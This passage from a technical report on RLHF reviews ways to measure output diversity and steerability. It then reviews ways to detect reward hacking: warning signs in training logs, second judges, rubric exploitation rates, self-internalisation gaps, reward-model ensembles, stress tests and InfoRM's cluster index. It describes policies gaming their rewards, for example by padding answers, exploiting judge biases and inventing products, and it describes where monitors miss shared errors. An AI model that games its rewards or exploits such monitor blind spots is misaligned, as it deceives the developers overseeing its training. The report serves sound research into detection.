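The sums run over all the responses, $w_i$ is the chance that the user gets as far as response $i$, $u_i$ is the quality of that response from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the response is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. If ten responses include four distinct answers, each of quality 10, utility is 6.6 when those answers are the first four responses, but 4.3 when they first appear as the first, fourth, seventh and tenth. The quality ratings come from a reward model, so they may have the biases towards length and formatting described earlier.

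A count of distinct answers ignores how often each one appears. Suppose ten samples fall into clusters of 7, 1, 1 and 1. There are four distinct answers, as there would be with clusters of 3, 3, 2 and 2, but most users would see the same one. The entropy of the clusters takes their sizes into account:

$$H=-(0.7\log 0.7+3\times 0.1\log 0.1)\approx 0.94$$

The exponential of this entropy is the effective number of answers, the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. It is about 2.6 for the uneven clusters and 3.9 for the more even ones.

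The Vendi score extends this idea to responses that are partly alike by using the similarities between their embeddings instead of separate clusters. It is 1 if all the responses are identical and equals the number of responses if they are all unrelated. Karouzos and colleagues found that the average score for 16 responses fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On school maths problems, the score fell to 1.3.

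### Token entropy

Developers can calculate entropy during training without sorting any responses. They compute the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities at each step of a response and average it over all the tokens in a batch.

That average can be misleading, because one token may decide the whole answer while another makes no difference. Suppose a model's first token selects one of four jokes with equal probability, and the remaining 49 tokens are then fixed. Its total entropy is 1.39 nats, or 0.03 per token. A second model always tells the same 50-token joke but chooses evenly between two synonyms at ten points. Its entropy is 0.14 nats per token, about five times as high. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes variety in token predictions from variety in finished responses, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based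 training affect the two differently.

Token entropy may still help to predict when training will stop improving a model. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained models on maths and coding with verifiable rewards. When they took no steps to maintain entropy, it dropped sharply early in training, and test performance followed this formula:

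$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

$R$ is performance, $H$ is the policy's token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the results. If, for illustration, $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.8, accuracy is 26% at an entropy of 1 nat, 47% at 0.5 and 60% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so 60% is the ceiling. A developer could estimate the ceiling from the early part of a run. The experiments don't show that the formula holds for RLHF, where a policy can also raise its reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

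### Success within several attempts

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts, A solves almost every problem and B still solves only half, because its extra attempts repeat the first.

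A model can get a high pass@k without giving varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that every Olmo 3 model they tested solved 94–97% of school maths problems within 16 attempts. The Think model was right 93% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, so it could score high even though its solutions had become nearly identical in meaning. Guessing also inflates pass@k when there are few possible answers. A model that picks yes or no at random will almost always be right at least once in 16 attempts.

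### Similarity between models

Switching models doesn't give a user new ideas if both models give the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of real open-ended prompts with human ratings. The paper reports that models repeat themselves and also resemble one another, and presents this as a danger to the variety of human expression.

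Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of the evidence. The original paper's main example was that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several analyses contradicted this, including one that labelled each response by what it compared time to. They also object to using the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts as the baseline. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, even if different poets wrote them. Part of the effect survived their re-analysis, and they don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

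### Default answers and steerability

All these tests use neutral prompts, so they measure a model's default behavior. A model that usually suggests meat recipes may still write a good vegan one on request, and a narrow default does less harm if it can. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* whether training also weakens this ability to change, which they call steerability.

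The study used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions in which both answers are reasonable, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. The questions cover six cultural values, each with two opposing sides. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model towards each side, for a total of 12 runs, and tested the copies on questions held back from training. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each side when instructed to.

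After supervised fine-tuning, a Llama 3.1 model defaulted to the trained side on 100% of questions, compared with an even split on average before. Steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%, and the model's success at recognising which answer matched a described view fell from 76% to 11%.

The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. A judge rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When the researchers asked for the side opposed to training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The model could still argue for a view it almost never chose in the multiple-choice test, so the loss a user would notice in conversation is much smaller than the 0.9% figure implies.

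The researchers also trained Llama models with RLHF, using learned reward models. With a KL penalty of 0.2, the models chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions. This rose to 69% when the penalty was weakened to 0.05, and to 92% at 0.001. With the weakest penalty, reward models trained on 75–25 splits of opinion gave 93%, almost the same as unanimous labels, while 55–45 splits gave 70%. These percentages compare the probabilities of the two answer letters, and in most of the RLHF settings the letters together had less than 40% of the next-token probability.

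Default behaviour and steerability can change separately. After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every penalty strength, but its steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest. A test with neutral prompts would have shown little difference between these models. In the fine-tuned Llama models, extra training on recognising which answer fits which view restored steerability to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions.

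Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models on one-sided data and ran each configuration once. Their results show that training can cause this kind of damage, but not how much of it has occurred in commercial models.

### More varied than people

A low diversity score is a problem only if the right amount of variety is higher. For survey answers and computer programs, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) used people's own answers as the target. It measured collision, the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a model gives four answers with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, its collision probability is $0.7^2+3\times0.1^2$, or 52%. Dividing one by this gives 1.9, another kind of effective number. It is lower than the 2.6 from entropy because it gives more weight to common answers, so the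 two kinds of effective number can't be compared with each other.

The researchers divided each model's collision probability by that of people, so a ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than people. They call the opposite case, a ratio below 1, over-dispersion. They tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Three models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started close to 1.

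Programs rarely match exactly, so the researchers compared the structure of the code. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, but both Qwen models were more varied. This is good evidence that instruction-tuned models don't always produce narrower output than people. It doesn't show that the extra variety is useful. The human programs had all passed the site's checks, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the variety may come from different mistakes.

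Fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers brought the median survey ratios of all four models within 10% of 1. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to narrow a model, even though it caused most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3. The Olmo models learned from answers written by other models, whereas these four learned from the people whose variety they were supposed to match. But small amounts of data could move a model further from the human level. The model that started closest to that level became less than half as varied as people on one survey before it recovered.

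Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose measuring variety only among responses that are good enough. Suppose a base model gives ten different answers, two of them good, and a tuned model gives ten good answers, seven of them equivalent and the other three all different. The base model has more distinct answers overall (ten to four), but the tuned model has more distinct good ones (four to two). According to Karouzos and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models kept more diversity among high-quality outputs.

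### A check that developers can repeat

To detect narrowing during training, developers can give every checkpoint the same set of prompts. Most should have many good answers, such as requests for names, stories or advice. A few should have only one good answer. Narrowing is desirable on those few, and comparing them with the rest helps developers distinguish it from an unwanted loss of variety. Developers should keep all these prompts out of training, or the policy may learn to vary its answers only on them.

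The temperature has to stay fixed as well. If a model gives two one-word answers with probabilities of 70% and 30% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes the split to 80–20 without any training. NoveltyBench used a temperature of 1 and the Olmo 3 study used 0.6, so their scores aren't comparable even where the measures are similar.

The number of samples also affects the result. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each. Ten samples contain about two distinct answers on average, while 100 samples contain about seven. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples, but only a 5% chance of not appearing in 60. A developer might use 16 samples at every checkpoint and 60 before release, but should compare only scores from equal numbers of samples.

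For each prompt, the developer can remove bad responses, group the rest by meaning and calculate the effective number of answers. The number of responses removed is worth recording, since a model with few good answers left will appear narrow for a different reason. People should check a sample of the groups, given how often the NoveltyBench classifier disagreed with human labels. Comparing one response from each prompt can then reveal a style that has spread across prompts.

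Developers can measure what training has changed by comparing the trained model with the reference model at the same settings. Human answers are a better baseline for how much variety is desirable, if each answer comes from a different person. The eight people who wrote answers for NoveltyBench all worked or studied at the same institution, so Zhang and colleagues treat the variety in their answers as a lower bound for people in general. Even so, their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. If only eight human answers are available, the developer should compare them with eight samples from the model.

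When variety falls below the baseline, the developer can repeat the prompts and explicitly ask for a different viewpoint or style. If the answers change as requested, changing the default prompt may be enough to restore variety. If they stay the same, the training has probably also made the model harder to steer.

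## What do training logs and independent judges reveal?

Training software records numbers at every step of an RLHF run, including the average reward, the KL divergence from the reference model and the length of the responses. Developers can monitor these with almost no extra effort, but none of them measures true quality. A stronger test is to score the same responses with an evaluator that training does not use. If the reward keeps rising and the second score does not, the policy may be exploiting the reward model. But the second evaluator also makes mistakes, and the reward model may share some of them.

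### Warning signs in the training log

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) followed a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model through basic PPO training. The policy learned particular patterns that earned unusually high rewards, a failure the paper calls pattern collapse. When rewards and human judgements diverged, three other measurements changed sharply: the KL divergence, the response length and the perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. But an experiment on a failing run can't show how often the same changes occur in healthy ones. Every common warning sign also has a harmless explanation:

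| Number in the log | Possible warning | Harmless change that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | A sudden jump, or growth that never slows | The policy has learned a useful skill or a required format |
| Spread of reward | A few responses score far above the rest, or all score the same | The policy has solved a few hard prompts, or mastered the easy ones |
| KL divergence | Drift speeds up | The policy has adopted a style that developers wanted |
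| Response length | Steady growth or shrinkage, or every response the same length | The new answers include necessary detail or leave out padding |
| Repetition | The same phrases keep coming back | The prompts call for lists, code or standard warnings |
| Value loss | A jump after a stable period | The prompts or the scale of the rewards have changed |

The standard deviation of reward can help distinguish a small gain on every response from a large gain on a few. Suppose the average reward rises from 1.0 to 1.5, and the standard deviation was 1.0 at the start. If every response gained half a point, the standard deviation is still 1.0. If a random tenth of the responses gained five points and the rest gained nothing, it is now 1.8. In the second case, developers should read the highest-scoring responses, since the log can't show whether they are excellent or score well through a trick.

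Response length is the warning sign with the most evidence behind it, but it rises in almost every run, so an alert triggered by any increase would go off almost every time. Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to limit length during PPO, including a stronger KL penalty and a direct penalty on length, and responses still became longer than the starting model's every time. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) also describes length and reward rising together early in PPO training.

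A higher threshold may work better. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a guide for people who train models, recommends investigating when average length changes by more than 30%. The three PPO runs by Singhal and colleagues described earlier allow a rough check of this rule of thumb. Length rose by 130% on WebGPT, 59% on RLCD and 27% on Stack Exchange. The rule would have flagged the first two runs, where length accounted for most of the reward gain, but not the third, where about half of the gain was unrelated to length. Three runs are too few to establish a threshold.

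Shorter responses can be a warning too. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that training for factual accuracy made a model's summaries too short, while training for overall quality made them too wordy. A short summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The paper's assistant models also overused stock answer formats. Counting phrases that recur across different prompts could reveal this.

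Von Csefalvay's sample program prints a warning when KL divergence exceeds 0.5. That is a large drift if the software reports an average per token, since it amounts to 100 nats over a 200-token response, but a very small one if the software reports the total for a response. Even with the right units, no single threshold suits every run.

Value loss is the critic's average squared error in predicting reward. If the critic predicts a reward of 1 and a response earns 4, the squared error is 9. Value loss may therefore jump when the policy finds a new exploit. But once the critic has learned to predict 4, the loss falls again while the exploit continues, so a jump can mark only the start of the exploit. GRPO has no critic and therefore no value loss. *Secrets of RLHF* plots training loss but identifies perplexity, KL divergence and length as the informative signals.

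DPO training software usually logs how often the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. The DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues showed that this accuracy is a poor guide to quality, although von Csefalvay advises that it should approach 100%.

Developers can add standard benchmarks to the log. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* tracked tests of maths, programming and general knowledge during PPO, and treated a decline on any of them as a reason to stop. The final model lost little or nothing on these tests. Such tests detect lost skills, but a model can keep its maths score while learning to flatter users.

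### Comparing the reward with a second score

In an early version of the stronger test, which Eisenstein and colleagues describe, Bai and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained the policy on one reward model and scored its responses with both. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models had started from language models pretrained on the same text, so they probably shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore think the gap may have understated the problem.

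Newer experiments often use language-model judges, and many study rubric rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to one prompt, such as "mentions that the two medicines interact". A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Ordinary RLHF uses a learned reward model instead, but a policy can exploit either kind of reward because both are imperfect measures of quality.

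*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple procedure. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers a fixed set of prompts unlike those in training. Both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the answers. The developer tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge marks as unmet.

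The important measure is the change in the gap between the two judges' average scores. If the training judge's average rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and the stronger judge's rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the gap stays at 0.10, and the training judge just scores higher by a constant amount. If the stronger judge's average rises only to 0.45, the gap grows to 0.25. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove this divergence.

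Many biases are not fixed in this sense, however. Suppose the stronger judge adds 0.1 for every extra 100 words. If the answers grow from 200 to 400 words, the same preference for length raises the score by 0.2 without any improvement in quality, which could hide a real decline.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar comparison to measure how much of what a policy learns is exploitation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. In each field, they used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the training judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded responses to 300 test prompts at every checkpoint.

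At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. If the training judge newly credits 100 equally important criteria and all three panel members reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%. Requiring all three to reject a criterion keeps the estimate low.

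| Field and training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The medical runs showed the same divergence on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy kept improving to the end.

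The training judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted content that was only on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because rubrics are hard to check, not because of weaknesses specific to one model. If so, the panel may sometimes make them too.

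### A check that needs no second judge

Running three large judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalisation gap. They show the policy the rubric and sample ten responses to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same responses without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,C)}$$

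Here $C$ is the rubric, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and the responses $y$ come from the policy when it is given the rubric. If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, the gap is $\log(0.4/0.5)$, or −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write answers that satisfy the rubric without being given it.

In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The two also agreed for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it did not show that the policies trained with the weak judge had stopped improving.

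These results are promising, but the researchers trained each configuration only once. The measure also needs a rubric that the policy can read, whereas ordinary RLHF has only a network that outputs a score. Nor can the measure reveal a bad rubric, since a policy may learn to satisfy a bad rubric perfectly.

A bad rubric was a serious problem even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the trained medical policy with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

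The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and a policy can satisfy many of these by adding text. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance. Still, developers have a reason to let the second evaluator judge the whole answer, because even a better judge will approve the same flawed answers if it applies the same flawed criteria.

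### Mistakes that both evaluators make

The comparison fails when the judge and the reward model share a bias. In the formatting experiments by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, the reward model FsfairX and the judge GPT-4 Turbo both strongly favoured bold type. If a policy trained on FsfairX added needless bold type, both scores would rise and no gap would appear. Wang and colleagues warn that when a language model provides the training signal, the policy's reward inherits that model's blind spots. Choosing the second judge from another model family reduces the risk of a shared bias but may not remove it, because most families learn from similar text.

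Human ratings can reveal some of these errors. The panel scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with human experts, on a measure that penalises both giving credit wrongly and failing to give it when it is due. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is about as well as human graders agree with one another, but they don't rule out errors common to the panel and the training judges. To test whether the judge becomes less reliable as the policy changes, a developer can ask people to grade a sample of responses from early and late checkpoints.

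An evaluator can become less reliable during training even if it is not used in training. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which training a model against one monitor sometimes weakened another that was not used in training. Developers may therefore need to recheck even independent evaluators during training.

### Failures on individual prompts

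The average score can rise while some answers get much worse. If 90 answers improve by one point each and ten fall by four points each, the average rises by half a point. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) therefore compared each response with the next checkpoint's response to the same prompt. It analyzed 1,920 such transitions on 64 prompts, using policies about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Two judges, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10.

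Abahana classified each transition by whether the proxy reward and the Claude judge's score went up or down. The counts below cover 120 of the 256 transitions in the most aggressive PPO run, which had no KL penalty. In the other 136, at least one of the two scores stayed the same.

| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Abahana's label | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 26 |
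| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 30 |

Some of the transitions labelled reward hacking were clear failures. When asked about tax software, one policy first recommended H&R Block and TurboTax, but at a later checkpoint it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which it had apparently invented. The proxy reward rose from −0.38 to −0.20, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

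In three of 12 settings, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking although individual prompts did. Abahana considers this the study's strongest result. The number of transitions behind it was 19 of 256 in one setting, 12 of 128 in another and only one of 128 in the third.

A more basic problem is that the counts in the table could easily have arisen by chance. If the reward and the judge's score moved at random and independently, each of the four classes would contain about 30 of the 120 transitions in which both scores changed. The actual counts are 26, 37, 27 and 30. By a standard chi-squared test, which treats the transitions as independent, random scores would differ from 30 by at least this much about half the time. The totals for all settings are 100, 127, 99 and 122, and chance would produce differences at least that large about one time in eight.

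One explanation is that the reward model had no useful information about these small changes in quality. The other is noise in the judges' scores. Each judge rated each response only once, and a language model can give the same text a 6 on one occasion and a 7 on another. In four checkpoint comparisons among the DPO and supervised settings, the average proxy reward stayed the same to within a hundred-millionth of a point, yet the two judges' average scores moved in opposite directions. The responses were almost certainly identical, which would make the changes in the judges' scores noise.

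Noise would also produce "hidden" failures, because with enough prompts, some will always get a slightly higher reward and a slightly lower rating by chance. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2 points, the number of reward-hacking transitions fell from 127 to 86. This threshold removes very small changes, but not a judge's random switch from 7 to 6.

### Predicting the next failure

Abahana also tried to predict which transitions would count as reward hacking. The predictor was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, that used only information from the earlier checkpoint, including both judges' scores, the proxy reward, KL divergence, length and repetition. Its ROC-AUC was 0.821, which means it gives a randomly chosen reward-hacking transition a higher risk than a randomly chosen one that isn't reward hacking 82.1% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

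That figure overstates how useful the predictor would be in practice, because reward hacking was rare: only about 38 of the 576 test transitions were positive. The predictor flagged about 180 transitions and caught 30 of the 38, a recall of 0.789. The other 150 were false alarms, so its precision was 0.167. Picking 180 transitions at random would have caught about 12, so the predictor could still help reviewers decide where to look first. Abahana recommends it for that purpose, but not for certifying that a model is safe. A second predictor, a random forest, had a similar ROC-AUC but caught only four cases.

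The strongest predictor of reward hacking was a high earlier score from the Claude judge. Noise alone could explain this. Suppose a response deserves a 6, and the judge gives it a 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability. If the first rating is 7, a second rating of the same response will be lower two-thirds of the time, but if the first is 5, the second can't be lower. This effect, called regression to the mean, may also explain why a low earlier proxy reward predicted reward hacking, since an unusually low reward tends to be followed by a higher one. Together, a rising reward and a falling judge score make up the combination that Abahana labels reward hacking, and noise can produce it without any change in what the policy has learned.

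The test was also easier than predicting failures in a new training run. Abahana split the transitions at random, so the same prompts and runs appeared in both training and test data. The regression could have learned which prompts or runs produced more cases. Abahana acknowledges this limit and recommends testing on new prompts and runs.

Collecting several ratings of each response would reduce the noise. Rating unchanged responses again would show how many apparent failures come only from inconsistent judging. The study lacks that control, so it gives stronger support for recording results for each prompt separately than for any particular rate of reward hacking or any ability to predict it.

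### Several reward models at once

Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. They hope that when one model scores a bad response too highly, the others won't. Suppose five models give a bad response scores of 2.0, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.8. Training on the first model alone would reinforce that response. The mean of the five scores is 0, the median is −0.4, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement between the models, is about −1.

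According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Coste and colleagues (2023) used experiments with synthetic labels to argue that ensembles are effective at reducing reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five versions of T5, a small language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

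Ordinary tests hardly distinguished these models. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 smallest averaged 65.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. The reward models' rankings of the policy's responses also diverged during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

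Growing disagreement among reward models is a useful warning because it suggests that the policy has moved to responses whose scores the comparison data no longer determine. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so developers need to give the models a common one before comparing their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues did this by adding a training term that kept the sum of the two scores in each comparison pair close to zero.

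Ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. No ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Overly short summaries, wordy ones and stock answer formats persisted because every member of the ensemble rewarded them.

A simple model shows why adding members can't fix this. Suppose each reward model's error has a shared part with variance $s^2$ and an individual part with variance $e^2$. The error of the average of $m$ models then has variance

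$$s^2+\frac{e^2}{m}$$

If the shared error variance $s^2$ and the model-specific error variance $e^2$ are both 1, a single model's score has an error variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2, and adding more can never bring it below 1. How much the models disagree depends only on $e^2$, so if all five overrate a padded answer by three points, they agree as closely as they would on an answer they score correctly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) develops a theory of this problem and concludes that disagreement reveals errors specific to one judge but not errors that all judges share.

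*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on school maths problems whose answers were known, with the judgements of several language models as its reward. The model's accuracy first improved, then declined while the reward continued to rise. Using several evaluators instead of one made the reward curve smoother but did not prevent the decline, so a smooth reward curve does not rule out falling accuracy.

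Ensembles that need less compute have the same problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some in which several small output layers share one network, and others that use LoRA, which trains small additions to a network while keeping its main weights fixed. LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles with only separate output layers. But their members still share a pretrained network, which Eisenstein and colleagues identify as a source of common errors.

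Developers can also estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. Abahana scored each response four times, randomly switching off part of the model's final layer each time, and subtracted a penalty based on how much the scores varied. In the aggressive setting, 37 of 256 transitions were reward hacking without the penalty, compared with 29 with a small penalty and 28 with a larger one. The confidence intervals for both reductions include zero. A mistake that the reward model makes consistently would not raise the penalty.

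### Testing what moves a score

An evaluator stress test can reveal a shared error because it doesn't rely on disagreement. The developer makes two edited copies of a response. One loses its formatting but keeps its content, and the other keeps its formatting but loses something important, such as a correct step. A good evaluator should lower the second copy's score much more than the first's. Here is an invented example from two checkpoints:

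| Checkpoint | Original response | Formatting removed | Key step removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Late | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

At the early checkpoint, the formatting added 0.2 points to the reward and the key step added 1.5. At the late checkpoint, the formatting added 1.4 points and the key step only 0.3. The total reward had risen by a point, but it now depended mostly on formatting. A second evaluator with the same bias toward formatting would also have rated the change as an improvement, but scoring the edited copies reveals the bias in either evaluator.

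The test's reliability depends on the quality of the edits. As in the earlier formatting experiments, the edited copy may deserve a lower score if the formatting helped readers. The score may also fall because deleting a sentence left a paragraph that no longer makes sense. People or a separate program need to check that each edit changed only what the developer intended. The test also misses any exploit that nobody thought to edit out, so a developer who tests only bold type and lists won't discover that the policy has started praising its users.

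There is less evidence for this method than its published figures suggest. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) reported a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They later retitled the paper *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, which gives the same two figures alongside the stress test. In the 2025 version, the figures are for a set of six detectors for Atari games, simulated robots and other small environments, checked against 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. None of the six edits an output and scores it again, as a stress test does. Two of them compare the proxy with the true reward, which developers of a chatbot can't observe. The figures therefore don't show how well a stress test would detect reward hacking in RLHF.

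Planting a known bias in the judge would test detectors more fairly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed, CHERRL, that adds chosen biases to a language-model judge and then trains a policy on the judge's scores. The researchers know which bias the policy could exploit, so they can check whether a detector finds it in the rollouts. The same method could be used to evaluate a stress test, with unbiased judges included to measure its false alarms.

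## Can the networks' internal activity reveal reward hacking?

Several newer detectors use the internal activations of the reward model or the policy, rather than the outputs that training logs and judges rely on. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these activations often differ between ordinary and hacked responses. But in most of the tests, another language model decided which responses were hacked, so the results can't show that the detectors beat an independent judge.

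### What a hidden representation is

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, each layer takes in a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes on an updated list. Researchers call these lists hidden representations, or activations. The last list determines the probability of each possible next token in a policy, and the score in a reward model.

Suppose a reward model's last list had only two numbers, one for correctness and one for flattery, and the score was their sum. A plain correct answer with the list (3, 0) and a flattering wrong answer with the list (0, 3) would both score 3, so a detector would need the list to distinguish them. In real models, one number rarely stands for one quality. And if the reward model computes nearly the same list for a padded answer as for a thorough one, no detector that reads the list can tell them apart.

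### A reward model with a bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model with a simpler representation. It compresses each response into a short list of at most 128 numbers and computes the score from that list. Training maximises

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\,I(X;S\mid Y)$$

Here $X$ is the text of the responses, $S$ is the short list, and $Y$ is the choice a person made between them. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another. The first term rewards the list for predicting people's choices, and the second penalises it for carrying anything else about the text. This $\beta$ is separate from the one in the RLHF objective.

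In practice, the penalty is a KL divergence. The model gives each entry in the list an average and a spread, then draws a random value from the normal distribution they define. The penalty measures how far that distribution is from a standard normal one, so it is zero for an entry that is pure noise. Moving the entry's average from 0 to 2 adds 2 nats to the penalty, or 0.2 after multiplying by a $\beta$ of 0.1, so this is worthwhile only if it improves the model's predictions by more than 0.2.

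The bottleneck removes information that doesn't help predict people's choices. Answer length does help predict them in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, so the objective doesn't clearly favor removing it. Policies trained with InfoRM still wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model.

Miao and colleagues also used InfoRM to examine policies trained on an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 labelled a response as overoptimised if it was too cautious, missed what the user wanted or contained a lot of repetitive, meaningless text. Most of the labelled responses had InfoRM representations far from those of the reference model's responses. The Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this in three steps:

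1. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups the policy's responses by their InfoRM representations.
2. For each cluster, the program finds the centre and its distance to the nearest response from the reference model.
3. It multiplies each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and adds up the results.

$$\mathrm{CSI}=\sum_i |C_i|\,d_i$$

If 1,000 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the CSI is 100. If 100 of them then move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, the CSI rises to 590. The CSI also rises with the number of responses, so developers need to use the same number at every checkpoint.

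With an ordinary reward model, the CSI on one set of prompts jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The researchers found that, on all 16 datasets they tried, sudden changes in CSI coincided with the appearance of outliers. The index therefore detects a failure after it has begun rather than predicting it, and the researchers acknowledge some delay. They present their evidence in plots and don't report detection or false-alarm rates.

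They also propose a rule that stops training automatically when the latest change in CSI is more than ten times the average of all earlier changes. If earlier changes averaged 20, the jump from 100 to 590 would stop the run. But a CSI that rose by 20 at every check would never trigger the rule, however high it went.

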